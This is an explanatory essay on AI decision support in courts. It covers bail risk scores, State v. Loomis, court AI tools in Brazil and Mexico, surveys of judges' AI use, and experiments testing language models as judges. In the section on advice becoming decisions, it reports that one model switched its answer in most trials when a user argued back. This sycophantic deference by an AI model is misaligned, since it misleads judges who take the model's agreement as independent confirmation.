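# AI decision support in courts and the role of the human judge

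## How courts use AI and what a judge decides

AI decision support in courts is software whose output a judge sees before deciding a case and may follow or reject. The output can be a number, such as an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, or text, such as a summary of a case file or a draft order. Courts in the United States have used statistical scores at bail hearings for more than a decade. Judges' offices began using language models, AI systems that produce text in response to a request, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Courts also use simpler software to sort incoming cases, transcribe hearings, translate documents and remove names from rulings before publication. Under most official guidance, these tools may inform a judge's decision but may not make it. How that rule applies depends on what deciding a case involves and on the stage of the work at which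 each tool is used.

### The steps of judging

Suppose the police have arrested a man for burglary, and a judge must decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge first finds the facts, such as what his record shows and whether he has a job and somewhere to live. Then the judge states the law, in this case the statute on whom a court may hold before trial, and applies it to him. If the law leaves a choice, as it usually does over the conditions of release, the judge uses discretion. Finally, the judge gives reasons, so that the man understands the decision and a higher court can correct a mistake. In practice, judges go back and forth among these steps, and may return to the facts if they have a doubt while writing the reasons.

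The step at which a court uses an AI tool matters because mistakes are easier to catch at some steps than at others. Anyone with a legal database can check in minutes whether a cited case exists. A misread witness statement takes longer to catch because somebody has to go back to the record. A discretionary choice has no single right answer to check against, so two careful judges may differ over it without either being wrong.

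Judges use a risk score, a number or category estimating how likely a person is to miss court or have a new arrest, when they exercise discretion. The score is not evidence that the person committed the alleged offence. Courts can use a language model at almost any step, to summarise the file (facts), search for precedents (law) or draft the order (reasons). The judge may later rely on an AI transcript to find facts, so transcription can affect the decision even though it, like sorting, mostly happens before the judge starts.

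### From a score to a category

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that dozens of US jurisdictions use at bail hearings. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from 1.5 million case records. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, reports in *Pretrial Readiness* that only about half of the records were usable, because in the rest the defendant had stayed in jail or the data had gaps. The PSA assesses the risk of three outcomes for people released before trial: missing a hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. It adds up points for nine facts about the defendant's age, charges and record. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, it converts the totals for the first two outcomes into scores from 1 to 6, and the third into a "violence flag" that is either present or absent.

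To act on a risk score, a court needs thresholds, the cut-off points between categories. The grid in Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* combines a person's scores for missing court and for a new arrest into a release level. A person who scores 2 for missing court and 3 for a new arrest falls in Release Level 1, release on a promise to return. One more point on the arrest scale puts the same person in Level 2, which requires check-ins at least twice a month until trial. That point corresponds to a nine-percentage-point drop in the grid's estimated chance of staying arrest-free, from 87% to 78%.

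Where to draw that line is a policy choice. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* lets a local team, usually including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, decide what goes in every box of the grid. Teams make different choices. In the *Sample Release Matrix* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County, California, the scores that place someone at Level 2 in Boone County place them at Level 1. The City of New Orleans sorts people into five "risk levels" and moves anyone with a violence flag up one level.

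The grid applies only after the judge has decided on release. It has no box for detention, because statutes determine who is eligible for that. The judge is also supposed to weigh the charges, what the lawyers and any victims say, and the person's work and housing. These matter because someone with no record will score very low even when charged with first-degree violence. A judge can always depart from the tool's recommendation, which is called an override, but the same APPR guide advises courts to limit the kinds of case in which they do so, since too many exceptions would bring back inconsistency.

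### Counting the errors

A threshold makes it possible to count how often the tool was wrong. In an invented example, a court has released 100 defendants, and the tool rated 30 of them as high risk for a new arrest and 70 as low risk.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Rated low risk | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group in which the predicted event occurs, here 25%. A *false positive* is a person whom the tool rated high risk but who had no new arrest. Of the 75 people with no new arrest, 15 were false positives, so the false positive rate is 20%. A *false negative* is a person whom the tool rated low risk but who had a new arrest. Of the 25 people with new arrests, 10 were false negatives, so the false negative rate is 40%. *Calibration* means that the stated risks match how often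 the event occurs. If the tool had given the high-risk group a 50% risk and the low-risk group a 14% risk, it would be well calibrated, because 15 of 30 and 10 of 70 had new arrests.

People can easily confuse the false positive rate, which is 20% in this example, with the share of "high risk" people who stayed out of trouble, which is 50%. A vendor could accurately quote the first figure and a defence lawyer the second.

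Moving the threshold changes the errors even if the tool stays the same. Suppose the court lowers it so that 20 more people count as high risk, five of whom had a new arrest. The tool now misses only 5 of the 25 people with new arrests, so the false negative rate falls from 40% to 20%. But 30 of the 75 people without a new arrest now carry the high-risk label, so the false positive rate doubles to 40%. Which threshold is better depends on how many people a court is willing to restrict needlessly to prevent one arrest, and the court can't get that number from the table.

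A risk score can also be well calibrated in one place but not in another. In Boone County's grid, people with the top new-arrest score of 6 have a 70% chance of staying arrest-free. The Superior Court of Calaveras County gives 47% for the same score, but that may not be a local figure, since APPR fills its template grids with results from the PSA's original development and validation studies. If 47% is the template figure, a Boone County court that relied on the template would expect 53 of 100 such people to have a new arrest, while its own grid implies 30. A court that adopts the PSA does not know its local rates until it has used the tool for a while and analysed the results.

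### How a language model produces a cited answer

A language model writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. On its own, it can produce a realistic citation to a case that does not exist. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a judge whose law clerk had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write the same memo. The tool's version cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake.

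Document retrieval is the usual remedy. A vendor or court first splits its collection of judgments and statutes into passages, and software converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a judge types a question, the software converts it the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. It then gives the language model the question, those passages, and an instruction to answer from the passages. The model writes its answer and marks which passage supports each sentence, and the software turns the marks into links that the judge can open.

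The links now lead to real documents, but the search may miss the controlling case or fetch one that a later court has overruled, and the model may misstate what a genuine judgment held. Someone still has to open the link and read the judgment. Jaitley and colleagues likewise say that legal research products with access to case databases can reduce the risk of fake citations, but that wrong summaries of holdings are harder to eliminate.

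Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has had its own language-model assistant, MARIA, since 16 December 2024. The court said the tool was meant to assist people, not replace them (MercoPress, *Brazil's STF launches AI writing tool*, 2024). According to Correio da Manhã (2024), its first uses included drafting summaries of justices' votes and helping with the reports that describe an appeal, and users can edit the drafts inside the court's case system. A summary restates what the justice has already decided, but a report can influence how the justice sees the facts if they read it before reaching a view.

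### Tools that sort, search and explain

VICTOR, a tool at the same Brazilian court, helps sort new appeals by topic. Brazil's judicial system had about 82.7 million pending cases in March 2024, according to National Council of Justice data cited in *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (Coelho, 2025). The Supreme Court hears a constitutional appeal only if the question matters beyond the parties, and it keeps a list of such questions by topic. The court began the VICTOR project with the University of Brasília at the end of 2017. The tool turns scanned pages into text, separates the documents in a file, and suggests which topic a new appeal belongs to. An analyst then checks the suggestion.

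Coelho sent the court eleven questions and received answers in June 2025. The court said that VICTOR was in full use and was right about 90% of the time on the most frequent topics. It gave no figure for other topics, and the tool automatically stops making suggestions on those that seldom come up. The 90% is the court's own estimate, and its answers do not show how often analysts catch VICTOR's errors. Matching an appeal to a topic is a small part of applying the law. Coelho argues that if VICTOR attaches the wrong topic and the analyst misses it, the court may admit one appeal and refuse another that raises the same constitutional question.

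When asked whether it publishes any account of VICTOR's gains and failings, the court said no, because the tool only makes suggestions. Mexico's Supreme Court (Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación) gave a similar reason when asked about its search tools, Buscador Jurídico and JusticIA. In *Varios CT-VT/A-11-2025* (2025), its technology department replied that a question about audit capacity did not apply because search engines do not make decisions. At that time, the department described both tools as semantic search, or search by meaning. By April 2026, the Mexican court's *Notificación de Respuesta* (2026) described JusticIA as including generative AI and language models. The department also confirmed that nobody had audited the software behind the two tools, or Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which court staff can use for general queries. The fact that a tool does not make decisions is a weak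 reason to skip such checks, because a search that leaves out a precedent can change a ruling.

Sor Juana, another Mexican tool, serves the public. Justice Ana Margarita Ríos Farjat's team built it to explain the public versions of her draft judgments, with the help of Streamlit, Google and Pinecone, as heise online's *Mexico* reported. Pinecone is a database for the search by meaning described above, so Sor Juana probably works by retrieval. TecScience's *Sor Juana AI* describes its purpose as helping non-experts understand rulings. It is therefore not decision support, though a bad explanation could still mislead someone about their own case. It is unclear whether the tool is still running. In April 2025 the technology department referred questions about it to the justice's office, which had not yet replied when the court's transparency committee ruled on the request. The department's 2026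 list of AI software acquired or developed since January 2025 does not include it.

Anonymising tools also work mainly on finished rulings. AymurAI, developed in Argentina, helps court staff remove identifying details and collect data from judgments. In a University of Brasília dissertation, Macedo finds that AI in Brazil's courts is still mostly used to classify, summarise and sort cases.

### How many judges use AI

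In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 US federal judges in their study population, and 112 (22.3%) responded. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, 22.4% used one daily or weekly, and 38.4% had never used any.

The 60% figure is the less reliable of these numbers. It includes the 19.6% who answered "rarely". Asked later what they used AI for, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had already reported using one of the listed tools. The share of users is between about half and three fifths, depending on which answer is correct.

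Judges use AI more for research and document review than for writing or making decisions. Among 110 judges surveyed, the most common uses were legal research (30.0%) and reviewing documents (15.5%). Only 1.8% drafted orders, opinions or other case documents with AI, and 2.7% edited them with it. Five judges said that AI informs their decisions and two said that they use it to make decisions, but the published answers do not show what those two meant. Even infrequent use can be unsafe. One respondent had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified, an error at the first step of judging.

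Judges' answers suggest that staff use AI somewhat more than judges do. Of the judges, 39.8% said others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and a few admitted that they did not know what their clerks did. About a quarter (24.1%) had no official AI policy for their chambers, and 20.4% formally prohibited AI. Nearly half (45.5%) said court administration had provided no AI training.

The margin of error is about nine percentage points, assuming the judges who answered resemble those who did not. Judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. Only six appeals judges took part, and the survey left out state courts, where most American judges sit. The twelve tools are all chatbots or legal research products, so the results don't show how many judges see risk scores. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), published that July, still used these figures.

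The usual worldwide figures are older and rougher. UNESCO (2024), in a consultation draft of its guidelines for courts, reported from a 2023 survey that 93% of respondents were familiar with AI and 44% were already using tools such as ChatGPT for work. Only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines or provided AI-related training, a figure often misquoted as the share with guidelines alone. The Internet Governance Forum's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems by Judiciary* (2024) puts the sample at just over 500 people in 96 countries. That is five or six per country on average, too few to describe any single judiciary. Tse (2024), in *UNESCO Draft Guidelines for AI use in Courts and Tribunals for Comments*, notes that the respondents were "judicial operators", which includes prosecutors and lawyers as well as judges. Because UNESCO's 44% and the American 60% come from different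 groups answering different questions, the gap between them does not measure growth in AI use.

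## Whether AI should advise the judge or decide the case

Several separate arguments support the rule that AI may inform a judge but not decide, and some are much stronger than others. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025) sets out most of them. Satterthwaite is an independent expert serving as the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, and her report went to the General Assembly in July 2025 as document A/80/169. She accepts that AI can help courts translate, transcribe and sort cases, but holds that people have a right to a human judge.

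### Why a person should decide

The legal argument for keeping a human judge starts from Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. The UN committee that interprets the treaty says this right has no exceptions. Satterthwaite reads Article 14 as requiring access to a human judge. If she is right, a court can't justify full automation on grounds of speed or accuracy, because the right is absolute.

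However, Article 14 does not say that the tribunal must be human, and Satterthwaite states her reading without deriving it. All judges were human when states adopted the treaty in 1966, so the states may have taken a human judge for granted or never considered the question. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in final decisions, but judges have a stake in that answer. "Access" to a human judge could also mean a right to have one rehear a case that software decided first. She insists that people with small claims should not have to give up human adjudication, but this does not rule out letting them choose to.

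Another argument for having a judge decide the case is that a judge who signs a ruling takes responsibility for its reasons. Lawyers can attack those reasons, a higher court can test them, and parties in later cases can demand the same treatment. Some of the people Satterthwaite consulted said that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. Paar (2026) likewise argues that AI's failings as a judge come from differences in kind between human and machine intelligence, and that better models will therefore not remove them.

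But judges' written reasons do not always reveal what moved them either. In the war-crimes experiment described below, the defendant's character appeared to affect federal judges' rulings, yet none of them mentioned it. *Can we trust humans with legal reasoning* (2026) goes further and argues that the predominant strand of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled reasoning. So the argument can't rest on human reasons being transparent, but a more modest version holds up better. Having to write reasons sometimes makes a judge notice that a decision doesn't work, and having to sign them gives the judge a motive to care. If the judge signs a draft that software wrote, the first benefit disappears and the second shrinks. Satterthwaite cites a related UNESCO warning that judges may explain why they departed from a tool's answer instead of explaining their decision.

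Accountability is a weaker reason for leaving the decision to a judge than it looks. The parties know who their judge is and can appeal, and a disciplinary body can remove a judge who takes bribes, whereas nobody can discipline software. However, a state could make someone else, such as the president of the court, answerable for an automated ruling, and an appeal court could correct it like any other. Naming the judge as the responsible person can also be unfair, because a judge who can't examine how a vendor built a risk score will still take the blame when it fails. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, examined the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires and found that overseeing high-risk decision-support systems is too big a task for judges alone.

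According to the argument from dignity, a machine would wrong the person it convicted even if it were wholly accurate. *AI in the Courtroom* interprets the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights in light of human dignity, and warns of dehumanisation when a person goes unheard or gets no human judgment or empathy. Satterthwaite quotes a 2025 ruling of Pakistan's Supreme Court that ties the legitimacy of justice to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience".

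The argument that a human should decide because a human can empathize is hard to rebut in a criminal trial or a dispute over a child. It is much weaker when a passenger wants compensation for a late flight and would never have met the judge anyway. Empathy also has a drawback, since a judge who can warm to one defendant can dislike another.

### Independence from governments and vendors

Satterthwaite's remaining argument concerns who controls the tool. In Poland, software allocates cases to judges at random, but the authorities have not published its source code. In a single draw, it gave 56 cases to one judge and few or none to others. A Warsaw court has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule on the system. The uneven draw may have been accidental, but outsiders can't tell. Someone who controlled the allocation could send cases against the government to judges who favour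 it.

AI tools in Chinese courts might influence how judges rule. Satterthwaite, citing a 2021 law-review article by Stern and colleagues, reports that the courts use AI with the stated aim of standardising their work. The tools monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges an incentive to match the model's output. She says such systems may increase political oversight and reduce judges' autonomy. She gives no figures on how often judges have changed a ruling for this reason, so the size of the effect is unclear.

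Monitoring of this kind can put pressure on judges even when they sign every judgment themselves. The pressure depends largely on who sees the record of departures. If software privately alerts a judge that a proposed sentence is unusually long, the judge can correct a mistake or decide that the case is unusual. If the alert goes to a superior who controls promotions, the judge has a personal reason to shorten the sentence. Official advice to limit overrides of American risk scores also aims at consistency, and a milder form of this pressure could arise if a chief judge began ranking colleagues by how often they overrode the scores.

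Courts can also become dependent on private vendors. Satterthwaite points out that few companies sell these systems, that a court may find it hard to leave its supplier, and that trade secrecy can hide how a product works. She recommends that judges decide which tools to adopt, after consulting technologists, lawyers and the public, and that courts publish key information about them. This is sensible, but it applies equally to tools that advise and tools that decide. Judicial independence is therefore a reason to control all judicial AI, including tools that leave the final decision to a judge.

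### The case for letting AI decide

Supporters of automated decisions can point to delay. About a third of the world's prisoners are awaiting trial. If someone spends six months in jail awaiting trial on a charge that carries a three-month sentence, even a careful hearing cannot undo that wrong. Satterthwaite describes a project by Citizens' Gavel, a Nigerian organisation, in which prosecutors scan a paper file and AI drafts a legal opinion on whether the person could be released. The project aims to cut the time from arrest to release from months to days, though she reports no results yet. She also accepts that, given Brazil's backlog, many people consider a tool that speeds up adjudication worth its risks.

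Satterthwaite repeats a 2020 figure that VICTOR, the Brazilian sorting tool, takes a couple of seconds to assess whether the court should admit an appeal, a task that takes a person 44 minutes on average. This does not shorten the hearing or the writing of the judgment, however, and a misfiled case may take longer than before.

Inconsistency is the other main complaint about human judges. Two people with the same record and the same charge can get different results because they came before different judges. A machine that decided similar cases the same way would remove that unfairness. If it also followed the law more closely than judges do, the usual worry about accuracy would become an argument for automation. Researchers have begun to test both possibilities.

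### Experiments with models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn. In the case, a military commander appealed against his conviction for helping an allied army commit war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

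The case came in four versions, each combining one of two precedents with a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant. One precedent made such proof unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the other made it necessary, which favoured reversing it. The sympathetic defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while the unsympathetic one ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The experimenters treated his attitude as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version. A later round of the original study had added 91 law students. The figures below are the shares who upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and counts in the paper.

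| Defendant and precedent | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent favours upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic, precedent favours reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent favours upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent favours reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o responded to the precedent but not significantly to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran call the model's approach formalist (deciding by legal rules alone) and the judges' approach realist (also weighing considerations outside the law).

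The table supports a more cautious conclusion than the headline finding. GPT-4o upheld about three quarters of convictions even when the precedent favoured reversal, and Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding. Oddly, the judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction twice as often when the precedent favoured him as when it was against him. With 31 judges spread over four versions, a few of them could have produced that pattern. The precedent was also only persuasive, so a judge who departed from it broke no rule.

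Posner and Saran repeated the test on o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, and on GPT-4o with different randomness settings. In 12 of these 14 reruns, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But sympathy did affect decisions in four of the eight reruns that used the full documents, once in the wrong direction. The trial judgment and precedent had been too long for GPT-4o, so it had worked from its own summaries of them. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising removed the subtle cues about the defendant. That doesn't quite fit with their statement that the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

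*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more typical case than a war-crimes appeal, a car accident from an experiment by Klerman and Spamann on 61 federal judges. A passenger had suffered harm worth $750,000 in pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the choice of law made a difference of $500,000. In some versions the judge sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In others the judge sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied the location of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

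GPT-5 gave the expected legal answer in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. Other models varied widely:

| Decision-maker | Gave the expected legal answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

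GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied South Dakota's standard in every case, which made it wrong in every Wyoming case. A court system that used one such model everywhere would replace scattered human mistakes with the same mistake in every courtroom, although auditors might find that mistake more easily.

The judges' 52% probably overstates their errors, because they had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, since it lets a court weigh several connections to each state. But discretion can't explain all the errors. In the Wyoming version with a Kansas accident and a sympathetic plaintiff, only about a third of a small group of judges followed the firm rule.

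One possible reason is that the judges disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, though the law called for it in 46%. They took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down as unconstitutional. A realist could say that the judges recognised an injustice before the law changed. A formalist could reply that the Kansas court changed the law openly, after argument, whereas a judge who quietly picks the wrong state's law makes a party lose because of an unstated view. Posner and Saran lean towards the realists. They think it counts against GPT-4o that it decided like students, because few people would prefer students to experienced judges. This assumes that experience improved the judges' decisions in this case, which is the point in dispute.

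Both experiments used fixed arguments from each side. In real litigation, one lawyer is often better than the other. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much that sways a model. The study used 15 appeals on which real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides, with the advocates assigned to sides at random. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judge: stronger and weaker reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek 3.1, Mistral's small models, and Qwen3 in two sizes.

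The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. If the quality of advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win half the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the range was 63% to over 90%. Some of this advantage is proper, since a judge should be open to a better argument. Human judges can be persuaded too, which is why people hire good lawyers.

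The effect of order is harder to excuse. Suttle and Lillis swapped which side came first in the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates. The winner changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1, and 58% for GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting. Even at the lowest of these rates, about one litigant in nine would win or lose because of which side came first.

The three studies are consistent with one another if models are reliable where the law gives a clear answer and unstable where it does not. That favours automating routine cases and counts against automating the contested ones that most need a judge. Developers have since released newer models than any tested here, so the percentages are already dated, and the trend in the car-accident study was towards stricter rule-following. Fast turnover is also a problem for courts that depend on a vendor. The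 preview version of Gemini 3 Pro went out of service before Suttle and Lillis could run their follow-up, so they had to use its successor. A court that relied on that version would have had to repeat its tests on the replacement.

### When advice becomes a decision

Even if AI cannot replace a judge, it does not follow that AI should assist one, though many people draw that conclusion. Software too unreliable to decide a case still makes mistakes when it advises, and the judge has to catch them. The presence of a judge may even lower the standard the software has to meet. A court that proposed to let software decide bail would face demands for proof, legislation and a public argument, but it may face none of these if it buys the same software as an aid, because the judge is supposed to be the safeguard. If busy judges then mostly accept the software's output, the court has delegated the decision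 without the checks that open delegation would have required.

Experiments can measure how often judges accept such output, but Satterthwaite explains why the line between advising and deciding is hard to draw even when the judge is attentive. A summary that omits or plays down some of the evidence may lead a judge to disregard that evidence. Suppose the file of the man arrested for burglary contains a letter from an employer offering to keep his job open, and the AI summary omits it. The judge reads the summary carefully, weighs everything in it and sends him to jail. The summary contains no false statements and the judge has made the decision personally, but the omission may have settled it. Satterthwaite's other example is a tool that rewrites a judgment to make it clearer, which may alter its legal meaning. Replacing "may" with "must" in an order would be enough to do this.

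Checking against the original would catch both problems, but as she notes, a judge who repeats all the tool's work saves no time.

A chatbot asked for a second opinion may change its answer because the judge disagrees. Suttle and Lillis had models decide a case without hearing any arguments, then gave them an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11% to 18% of trials when it saw only the facts and the argument, but in 55% to 66% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. GPT-5.1 showed no such tendency. A judge who argues with a model that has this tendency may take its agreement as confirmation, when it might have agreed just as readily with the opposite view.

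A tool that only advises could also have slower effects on judges and the law. Satterthwaite fears that judges who rely on AI could lose the ability to research, draft and reason. Judges from common-law countries, where courts develop the law through precedent, asked her whether the law would stagnate if their tools learned only from past cases. These are predictions, and she offers no measurements.

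A better approach is to assign each task entirely to software or to a person. Software can transcribe a hearing, for example, while a person decides guilt. Trouble is most likely in shared tasks, where neither the judge nor the software has clearly done the thinking. For those, a court should require evidence that judges decide better with the tool than without it. Satterthwaite mentions a randomised trial in Pakistan, still running when she wrote, that compares judges with and without a tool called JudgeGPT.

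### Arbitration, where the parties consent

In arbitration, two parties agree, often in a contract signed long before any dispute, to accept the ruling of a private arbitrator. If both want software to decide, several objections to automated courts are weaker. The parties have given up a human judge voluntarily, and they may reasonably prefer a quick, cheap answer to a human listener. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept machine judges that they could not influence through appointments, but parties to an arbitration can at least choose who decides.

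Even when the parties consent, an AI arbitrator could favour the side with the better advocate or the side whose brief came first, and a company that uses the system repeatedly would have more chances to learn what persuades it. Consent also means little if a business puts an AI arbitration clause in its standard terms and the customer clicks "accept".

Parties who agreed to a human arbitrator have not agreed to software. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award (the arbitrator's binding ruling) for overreliance on AI. It raises the questions of how much reliance is too much and how anyone could detect overreliance in an award with no obvious sign of it, such as an invented case. Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) links AI to changes in arbitration rules and to more challenges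 to awards.

Commercial disputes between well-advised companies are a reasonable place to try automated decisions, provided that both sides agree explicitly and can still go to court if the process was unfair. Courts could learn only a limited amount from such experiments, because many arbitrations are confidential and a company disputing an invoice is in a very different position from a defendant facing prison.

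### Sorting six court tasks

A court considering a tool can ask what a person could lose from a mistake (stakes), whether anyone can correct it afterwards (reversibility), and whether someone can detect it quickly using a source other than the tool (checkability). The answers differ across six common tasks. The ratings are judgements, and local facts could change them.

| Task | Stakes | Reversibility | Checkability | Suitable role for AI |
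|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a hearing | Usually low | High, if the court keeps the recording | High | Do the task, subject to correction |
| Deciding a fixed-sum flight-delay claim | Low for most people | High | High for the delay, lower for the airline's excuse | Decide first, with a human rehearing on request |
| Sorting an appeal by topic | Medium | High until the court refuses the appeal | High | Suggest a topic for staff to confirm |
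| Summarising evidence | High | Low if nobody notices | High for false statements, low for omissions | Help the judge find documents, not replace reading them |
| Deciding on release before trial | High | Low | Low | Inform release conditions, not detention |
| Deciding guilt | Very high | Low | Low | None |

Flight-delay claims are the best candidates for automated decisions. Satterthwaite reports that some states have begun using or considering automation for air passenger complaints, under a judge's supervision. Flight records show how late the plane was, and a court can order repayment if the software gets it wrong. If the airline argues that events were beyond its control, a person should decide the case, because that question takes more judgement. A person should also decide whenever the passenger asks, because even a small claim can matter a lot to someone who depends on the money,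 as Satterthwaite warns.

Sorting appeals by topic may lead to a final refusal, even though the task looks routine, so staff should confirm the topic first, as they do with VICTOR. A judge can check each statement in an evidence summary by opening the document behind it, but has no link to follow for a fact the summary left out. A tool that finds every document mentioning a particular employer is therefore safer than one that decides whether the employer matters to the case.

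Decisions about release before trial do badly on all three tests. A person wrongly held can lose a job or a home, and later release does not bring back the lost weeks. The court also cannot check the prediction, because nobody learns what a jailed person would have done if free. Satterthwaite recommends that predictive analytics never serve as a basis for detention. Using predictions to set release conditions is easier to defend, since a judge can relax an unnecessary check-in the following week. A finding of guilt is much harder to correct, because an appeal may take years. There is also often no independent record of the truth to check it against, and a defendant who faces prison has the strongest claim to be heard by another person.

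## What the law and court rules allow

A court considering an AI tool needs to read the legislation, the rulings of higher courts and its own judiciary's AI policy, because they differ on what counts as helping a judge and what counts as deciding the case. Wisconsin judges may use a risk score to set probation conditions but not to lengthen a sentence. Quebec's courts advise judges not to use a language model even to correct the grammar of a draft judgment, while Pakistan's Supreme Court approves of AI help with drafting. Some of these rules are binding, and others are only advisory.

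### State v. Loomis and secret risk scores

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had a report with his scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks of reoffending from 1 to 10, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge mentioned these scores when ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

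Loomis argued that the scores had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not test its accuracy. He also objected that the scores described groups of offenders rather than him, and that they took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the state's Supreme Court, rejected all of these arguments but limited how judges may use the scores.

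On secrecy, Bradley reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers listed in it, such as his twelve previous arrests, and argue that the scores were wrong. But checking the answers is a poor substitute for seeing the formula, because it doesn't show how much each arrest added to his score or whether the total predicts anything. Nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and studies from elsewhere conflicted. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. In its 2010 study, the department called COMPAS reliable, although the violence scale fell short of the conventional standard.

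Bradley accepted that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual. Wisconsin's corrections department had warned that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even with no violent offences. In her view, letting a COMPAS score determine the sentence would raise due process concerns, but weighing it alongside other evidence would not.

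The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor. The State said that it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Bradley did not resolve that dispute. She held that including sex makes the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex. To see how including sex can improve accuracy, suppose that 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with the same record reoffend. A tool that ignores sex would give all 200 people a 30% risk, which is too high for the women and too low for the men.

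That reasoning does not make sex a lawful input everywhere. Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim, the usual American challenge to laws that treat men and women differently, so the court did not rule on one. A court adopting a tool that uses sex still has to check that it complies with discrimination law.

Under the ruling, Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS to divert low-risk people from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it cannot be the determining factor in the decision about supervision. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate because, when the alternative to supervision is prison, a score that counts against supervision also counts in favour of prison.

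The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores
- the scores come from group data and cannot single out a high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
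- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, Wisconsin has not completed a validation study of its own, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change
- Northpointe's tool was meant for corrections staff deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

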